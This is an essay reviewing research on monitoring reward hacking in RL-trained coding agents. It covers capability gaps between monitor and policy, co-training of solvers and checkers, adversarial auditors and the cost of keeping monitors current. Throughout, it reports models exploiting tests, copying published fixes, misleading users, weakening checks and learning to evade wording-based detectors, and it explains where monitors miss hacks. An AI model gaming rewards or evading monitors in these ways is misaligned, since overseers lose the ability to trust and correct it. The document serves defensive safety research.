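Suppose a developer wants to use Opus 4.6 to monitor Composer 2.5. Composer seems to be almost 3 points ahead of Opus in the usual environment, but it is about 4.5 points behind in the strict one. Some of Composer's drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation, but the comparison still shows why developers should measure a capability gap where agents can't look up the answers.

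The next table applies the three questions to each of the main cases.

| Case | Source | Did the exploit take specialised skill? | Did the checker lack it? | Did overall scores hide the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering deleted code | Cursor | Yes | Not for the hacks it reports | Unknown |
| Searching for later fixes | Gui | In some cases | No monitor tested | Unknown |
| Taking over an internal system | Rogero | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
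| Copying published fixes | Jain | Mostly no | Not for the hacks it found | Copying inflated the coding scores |
| Shortcuts in multi-step tasks | Thaman | Mostly no | Fixed rules did the checking | Yes, for the two DeepSeek models |
| Misleading users and weakening checks | Zhang | No | Not for the cases it found | Unknown |
| Hacking without mentioning it | Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

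No case in the table shows a monitor missing a hack because it lacked the policy's skill. This is limited evidence against the worry, because people can report only the hacks that somebody eventually noticed. Thaman read 50 runs that the rules had flagged and 50 that they had not. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and Thaman found no hacks in the unflagged runs. But if one in every 100 unflagged runs contained a hack, a sample of 50 would include no hacks about 60% of the time.

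### Which models do the monitoring?

Monitoring is now an established part of safety work at large AI companies. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon and a pilot risk report by Anthropic (2025) both list it among their company's safeguards. A capability gap depends on which model does the monitoring and whether that model has had the same kind of training as the policy.

MiMo-V2.6's developers say their graders came from before the RL stage, but Cursor does not name the model behind its monitoring tools or the one that audited Opus 4.8. The monitor's identity matters because *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer 2.5 as built specifically for agentic coding and ranks it third on a coding-agent index. If the monitor was Kimi K2.5, the model Composer started from, it lacked all of that extra practice, but a leading general-purpose model might have been a better programmer than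 Composer.

Developers might choose a weaker monitor to save money. A single update can use thousands of attempts, and a coding agent's attempts can be very long, so having the most capable model read them all could make training much more expensive. A developer could instead have a smaller monitor screen the attempts and send only the suspicious ones to a stronger model, but the stronger model would then never see the hacks that the smaller one missed.

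### Would a monitor of the same generation keep up?

A good objection to this worry is that the skill gap between policy and monitor may be too small to matter. Leading developers now train their general-purpose models extensively on code, so a monitor from the same generation as the policy has probably had similar RL. Two results support this objection. Opus 4.6 beat the specialised Composer 2.5 in the strict environment, and Gabor and colleagues found that language-model judges were highly effective at detecting unambiguous hacks.

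The objection is strongest for a company like Cursor, which can use a more capable model from another company as its monitor. It is weaker for the company training the most capable model, because late in training the policy may be a better programmer than any finished model. The only equally skilled monitor may then be a copy of the policy, which is likely to share its mistakes.

A company could test the objection with models it already has. It would save the policy at several points during an RL run and choose possible monitors: the model from before the run, its latest released model, a copy of the current policy and a model from another company. Each monitor would attempt a sample of the training tasks in a strict environment, to show how far it lags behind the policy. The monitors would then judge the same hacks and honest attempts, with thresholds set to give them equal false-positive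 rates.

The hacks should include some that are obvious and some that take specialised knowledge to recognise. If the gap matters, the monitors that lag furthest behind should miss more of the specialised hacks but do about as well as the others on the obvious ones. If all the monitors have similar recall on the specialised hacks, the objection is probably right. With about 140 specialised hacks, the company would have a roughly 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 65%. The company might have to plant these hacks, particularly if the newest models cheat as rarely as the report relayed by Cawley suggests.

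A company could run another test on old training records. It could have a newer, more capable monitor reread them to find hacks that the original monitor missed. It could then give the original monitor a neutral explanation of the technique behind each hack and have it judge the hack again, along with honest attempts that look similar. If the original monitor could then tell them apart, it probably missed the hacks because it didn't know the techniques. If it flagged everything, the explanation would only have made it more suspicious.

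## Does training the monitor alongside the policy close the gap?

If a monitor falls behind because it stays fixed while the policy trains, an obvious remedy is to train both. This is called co-training, and it comes from older methods in which two models improve by competing. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network makes fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones. By 2022, AI safety researchers were proposing to train a policy and its monitor in a similar way, and to give the monitor extra training so that it would stay ahead.

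That proposal assumed the two models could be ranked on a single scale of capability. When skills are uneven, a monitor can be ahead of the policy overall but behind it in coding, so the extra practice has to cover the skills the policy is gaining. Most co-training methods since then were built to make models better at solving problems. They show that a model can learn to check work while a solver improves, but few test whether that model catches cheating.

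### How V1 trains solving and checking together

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, train a single model to write programs and to judge them in pairs. For each programming problem, training goes through these steps:

1. The model writes four solutions.
2. A program runs the problem's tests. A solution that passes them all earns 1, and any other earns 0.
3. The program forms pairs of solutions, using only pairs in which at least one solution is correct.
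4. The same model reads the problem and a pair, then scores each solution from 1 to 10. The program converts these scores to a scale from 0 to 1.
5. The program compares the scores with the test results and calculates a reward for the judgement.
6. Training reinforces both the successful solutions and the accurate judgements.

The reward for judging a pair is:

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\,\big]\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big)$$

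Here *v* is the score the model gives a solution, and *y* is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not. The bracketed term is 1 if *v* is within 0.2 of *y* and 0 otherwise. If the model gives the correct program 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, it earns 0.9. If it gives the wrong one 0.4 instead, it loses that half of the reward and earns 0.45.

The cut-off at 0.2 discourages hedging. Without it, a model that scored every program 0.5 would get a reward of 0.5 each time, even though its scores wouldn't distinguish programs that work from programs that don't.

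The rule about pairs also keeps the model, which both solves and judges, from earning reward by making its own work easy to judge. If training also used pairs of two wrong solutions, the model could write two empty programs, score both 0 and earn the full reward for judging. Under the rule, four empty programs earn nothing for solving and give the model nothing to judge. A similar problem could arise in any joint training, so a rising reward for checking doesn't prove that the checker has improved. Developers need to test the checker on work from outside the training run.

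Singh and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model this way for 150 steps, then had it write 16 solutions to each test problem and pick one by comparing pairs. It solved 53.9% of the problems in one version of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to judge solutions one at a time. Part of this difference comes from the method of picking. When a model trained only to solve problems also picked by comparing pairs, the co-trained model had a smaller lead of 3.6 points on one version of the benchmark.

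Co-training also improved solving. Given one attempt per problem, the co-trained model beat the model trained only to solve by 2.7 to 8.7 points on three benchmarks, even though it had written four solutions per problem during training, compared with the other model's eight.

Singh and colleagues also trained another model to judge solutions that the original model had written before training began. It did worse on all three benchmarks than the model that judged its own current solutions. Practice judging the policy's latest solutions therefore seems to help more than practice judging old ones.

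All of this concerns correct code, where "correct" means passing the tests. If the policy found a way to tamper with the tests, the same training would teach the model to give the hack a high score.

### Other ways to train a solver and a checker

The solver and checker can also be separate models. In *RL Tango* (2025), the solver is a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, and the checker is a general-purpose model of the same size. The checker starts out worse at mathematics, much like a general monitor paired with a specialised policy. It gets one update for every three solver updates and a reward when its final verdict on a solution matches the known answer.

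Early in training most solutions were wrong, and the checker quickly learned to label every solution incorrect. The researchers fixed this by weighting correct and incorrect solutions by the inverse square root of how often each occurred. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, each of the 10 correct ones counts three times as much as each wrong one. A monitor for reward hacking would face the opposite imbalance. Most attempts are honest, so it could do well in training by approving everything.

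The finished checker scored 43.9 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions. A mathematics model about ten times its size scored 45.5 but did worse than the checker on the two hardest parts. In a smaller experiment with word puzzles, the researchers froze one of the two models at a time. The checker soon stopped improving when the solver was frozen, and a solver trained with a frozen checker ended up worse than one trained without any checker.

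These results suggest that the two models help each other, but training gave the solver little incentive to deceive the checker because most of the solver's training signal came from the known answers. The weight on the checker's comments started at one tenth and then fell to one thousandth, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking. A policy would have a much stronger incentive to deceive a monitor whose verdict can cancel the whole reward.

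A checker can also write tests instead of giving verdicts. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), one model writes 16 solutions and 16 tests for each problem. A program runs every solution on every new test and on trusted tests that show which solutions are right. If all the right solutions pass a new test, the test earns a point for each wrong solution it catches. If any right solution fails it, the test loses a point for each wrong solution it lets through.

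Suppose 6 of the 16 solutions are right and 10 are wrong. A test that passes all six right solutions and catches seven of the wrong ones earns 7. A test that rejects one of the six and lets four wrong solutions through gets −4, and a test that every solution passes gets 0. A simpler reward, given to any test that all the right solutions pass, encouraged trivial tests. Under it, wrong solutions passed valid tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full scheme.

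On average, the full scheme raised the share of valid tests by 37.8 points and the share of correct programs by 5.3 points. Training the model only to write code did not make its tests more accurate, which fits earlier evidence that training a model to solve problems does not reliably make it better at checking solutions. Like hidden tests, these tests could catch some hacks but not a copied fix.

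Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, train the checker first and then freeze it. A model finds mistakes more easily when it can see a correct solution, so one copy of the model reads an attempt with that solution and writes feedback. Another copy, which sees only the attempt, learns to produce the same feedback.

On mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than a fifth of the time, the solver reached 27.4% after up to 20 rounds of feedback from the trained checker, compared with 20.6% with an untrained one. Further training with feedback from the frozen checker raised the solver's success rate before any feedback from 36.7% to 47.7%. A checker can therefore stay useful for a while without updates, but the rewards in this training also came from known answers rather than from the checker's verdict.

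### Why simultaneous training may not be enough

A monitor can train throughout the policy's run and still fall behind. In an invented example, the policy gains 12 points in a skill between consecutive monitor updates. If each update recovers all 12 points, the gap grows to 12 points before the update and returns to zero after it. If each update recovers only 60% of the new gain, the gap widens by 4.8 points each time and reaches 24 points after five updates.

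Much depends on what the update covers. If the monitor practises only on the policy's latest work, it may never make up its earlier shortfalls. If it also practises on older material, it might recover 60% of the whole gap each time. For a gain of *d* points per cycle and a recovery rate of *ρ*, the gap *G* after *n* updates is:

$$G_n = n(1-\rho)\,d \quad \text{(new gains only)}, \qquad G_n = (1-\rho)\,(G_{n-1} + d) \quad \text{(whole gap)}$$

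The table gives the gap just after each update, in points.

| Update | Recovers all of the new gain | Recovers 60% of the new gain | Recovers 60% of the whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 14.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 19.2 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 24.0 | 7.9 |

In the last column the gap levels off at 8 points, although it still rises to about 20 just before each update.

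Updating the monitor more often shortens the time in which a new hack goes unnoticed, but it doesn't make up for updates that teach the monitor too little. If the developers update it twice as often, the policy gains only 6 points between updates. When each update recovers 60% of that gain, the remaining 2.4 points add to the gap. There are twice as many updates, so the gap still reaches 24 points over the same amount of training.

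Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, saw similar problems in practice. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan research experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert. Its reviews were too expensive to use for every attempt, so a reward model built from the policy's starting model gave most of the scores. The researchers updated this reward model using the expert's reviews.

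Some runs updated only the reward model's instructions. After the story-writing policy had trained for 350 steps, these updates generally failed to restore the reward model's original level of agreement with the expert, similar to the incomplete recovery in the table.

In other runs, they retrained the reward model on the expert's numerical scores alone. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but within 200 steps the policy was again earning higher rewards for stories that the expert liked less.

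Retraining on the expert's written reviews worked much better. With 3,000 reviews at the start and 1,500 more for each update, the story-writing policy improved about 80% as much as it would have if the expert had scored every attempt. With 20,000 reviews at the start and 10,000 more for each update, it improved just as much as with expert scoring. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Their expert was also much more capable than the policy, and a company training the most capable model may not have such an expert.

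They also found it difficult to undo the damage once a policy had learned to exploit the reward model. This makes the timing of updates more important. A monitor that learns to recognise a hack after 500 steps can penalise it from then on, but the policy has already had 500 steps of practice.

### Training a monitor against a deliberate hacker

Developers can also try to find the monitor's weak spots before the policy does. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start with a fixed reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. They train a second model, the hacker, to get high scores from it by any means. At the same time, they train an auditor, a small classifier that uses the reward model's activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. The hacker receives more reward if it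 also gets past the auditor.

After a warm-up period, training updates the auditor only when the hacker is fooling it. The auditor also trains on older hacks that were difficult for it, so that it doesn't forget them. In the invented example, this kind of training on old material stops the gap from accumulating.

The researchers then freeze the auditor and use it to train the real policy. The policy's reward is:

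$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

Here *R* is the reward model's score, *A* is the auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine, and *γ* controls how severe the penalty is. For coding, *γ* is 3, so an answer with an *A* of 0.9 keeps 73% of its reward and one with an *A* of 0.2 keeps less than 1%.

In the coding experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the policy could write a general solution or exploit the visible tests. The table gives the share of answers that exploited the tests.

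| Training | Answers exploiting the tests |
|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.8% |
| Ordinary RL | 56.9% |
| RL after retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers | 32.3% |
| RL with the auditor | 18.4% |

The policy trained with the auditor also solved slightly more problems honestly than the one trained with ordinary RL (38.4% versus 37.1% on held-out tests). These results are the best evidence so far that a co-trained monitor can reduce reward hacking in code. But hacking was still almost five times as common as before RL. The hacking rates rely on GPT-4's labels, so the true rates could be higher.

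The auditor trained alongside the hacker, a stand-in for the policy. The hacker started from the same model as the policy, so it probably found many of the hacks that the policy would have tried early on. In a much longer run, the policy could gain skills that the hacker never had, and the frozen auditor would have no practice against the hacks those skills allow.

The next table shows how few of these methods deal with reward hacking.

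| Source | What trains | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | One model that solves and compares | Correctness |
| *RL Tango* | A solver and a separate checker, in turns | Correctness |
| Wang and colleagues | One model that writes code and tests | Correctness |
| Wu and Raghunathan | A checker, then a solver | Correctness |
| Ye and Benton | A policy, with regular updates to its reward model | Quality, and exploitation of the reward model in writing tasks |
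| Beigi and colleagues | A hacker and an auditor, then a policy | Reward hacking, including in code |

### Labels for hacks that nobody has recognised

Methods that train for correctness have a steady supply of labels, because a program can run the tests or look up the answer. There is no similar source of labels for hacks. Training a monitor on hacks that people have already identified might not make it better at recognising others. Wong and colleagues list as an open problem how to build a monitor without detailed knowledge of the behaviour it should catch.

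Beigi and colleagues partly avoid the need for labels. They count one of the hacker's answers as a likely hack if it scored higher than the answer people preferred, but its activations don't differ from those of a poor answer in the way the preferred answer's do. An auditor trained on examples chosen automatically in this way did about as well as one trained on examples labelled using task-specific measures of hacking, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.80.

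This would be hard to copy in the coding runs that matter most. It needs a preferred and a rejected answer for every task, as well as a reward model with activations to read, and unit tests provide neither.

Developers can still produce labels by planting loopholes in tasks. They could also adapt Wu and Raghunathan's method by giving one copy of the monitor a description of the planted loophole and training another copy to reach the same verdict without it. Nobody appears to have tried this for reward hacking. It would probably teach the monitor to look for the kinds of loopholes that developers can think of.

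To find out whether an update has taught the monitor a general skill, the developers could leave one kind of hack out of its training and then test it on that kind. If recall rises only on the kinds included in training, the monitor hasn't learned a general skill. *HACKTRACE* adds that such tests must control for the problem being solved. Otherwise a monitor could score well by learning which problems agents tend to cheat on, without recognising the cheating.

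### Shared blind spots and pressure to adapt

Co-training doesn't remove the mistakes that a monitor shares with a policy from the same base model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model could make the same mistake in its code and its own tests, but the trusted tests would expose the mistake. A monitor for reward hacking often has no trusted source to correct it.

Using several monitors doesn't necessarily solve this. Beigi and colleagues compared their method with several others, including one that finds answers on which two reward models disagree and retrains on them. With that method, 36.4% of the answers still exploited the tests, twice the rate with the auditor. They attribute the difference to biases that both reward models had picked up from the same training data. When two models share a bias, looking for disagreements between them can't reveal it. Wong and colleagues also found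 that hacks learned against one judge tended to fool others.

With co-training, a trick that works against the current monitor may fail after the monitor's next update, so the policy has less time to be rewarded for it. But the policy keeps training too, and may learn another trick. If the monitor is then trained only on recent attempts, it could lose its ability to detect the old trick, and the policy could start using it again.

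A monitor may not always need updates. The frozen monitors of Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept working when their scores affected only the reward. *HACKTRACE* reports that a detector that reads the policy's activations also kept catching shortcuts in the policy's own work throughout training, while the policy learned to evade a detector that relied on wording. The choice of monitor may therefore matter as much as how often it is updated, at least for hacks that its designers knew about.

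### The cost of keeping a monitor up to date

In *V1*, the model used half of its attempts in each training step to judge solutions rather than write them. This was worthwhile because practice at judging also improved the model's solutions. But a coding agent's attempts are far longer than solutions to contest problems, and a judge has to read two of them to compare them.

Expert labels can cost even more than computing. If an expert needs ten minutes to review one attempt, the 1,500 reviews per monitor update in Ye and Benton's smaller scheme would take 250 hours. A coding run with hundreds of commands would take much longer than ten minutes to review.

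Training can make a small monitor good enough to save some of this money. Wu and Raghunathan trained a 4-billion-parameter checker that helped the solver reach 26.4%, almost as high as the 27.4% it reached with a trained checker twice that size. A trained checker with 1.7 billion parameters did about as well as an untrained one with 8 billion. Detectors that read activations need even less compute. The one in *HACKTRACE* adds about as much time as the policy takes to generate one token (a word or part of a word).

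### Specialists, copies and broadly trained monitors

Instead of updating one general monitor, developers could build a specialist for each domain. Results from Beigi and colleagues give this some support. Their auditors trained on flattery or on padded answers were little better than chance at recognising coding hacks, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.55, while one trained on coding hacks reached 0.84. But the specialist had only a small advantage over an auditor trained on all three domains. With the specialist, 19.6% of the policy's coding answers were hacks, compared with 21.4% with the broader auditor. The benefit may come from including coding hacks in the training rather than from excluding other domains.

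According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025), checkers that only output a score take little compute to run but tend to work in a narrow domain, while checkers that write out their reasoning can handle more complex work.

A specialized monitor can also be too narrow. The probe that Wong and colleagues trained on hacks from their own environment prevented the shift in activations only when they repeated the three runs that supplied its examples. In runs that used the data in a new order, the shift lowered the probe's scores by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as for a probe trained on other kinds of data. The policy became harder to monitor even while it behaved well. A developer would also have to let the policy hack freely in a few runs first, which would be very expensive for a large model.

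The simplest way to get a monitor with the policy's coding skill is to copy the current policy. The copy needs no separate training, and it lags behind the policy only until the next copy is made. But skill at the task doesn't make it a good checker. Wu and Raghunathan trained their solver with RL until it stopped improving, and it was still only slightly better at checking its own work than the original model was.

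Training a copy of the policy to check the policy's work helped substantially, and this combination may be the most promising way to close a capability gap. The copy already has the new skill, and the extra training teaches it to use that skill as a reviewer. A second monitor from another model family could help cover the blind spots that the policy and its copy share.

Transluce, which ran the study of ordinary coding sessions, plans to keep pace with AI by training specialised oversight agents on very large amounts of safety-related data. Schwettmann describes this plan in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. One of Transluce's tools, Docent, turns a description of a behaviour into detailed criteria for finding that behaviour in records of an agent's work. Transluce also uses RL to train "investigator agents" that search for situations, including rare ones, in which a model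 behaves in a given way.

Such agents could supply many of the practice examples a monitor needs, and they could keep searching as the policy changes. But each search starts from a description of the behaviour, so it is better suited to finding new cases of a known hack than a hack nobody has thought of. The talk gives no measurements of how well an oversight agent keeps up with a policy gaining skill in one area.
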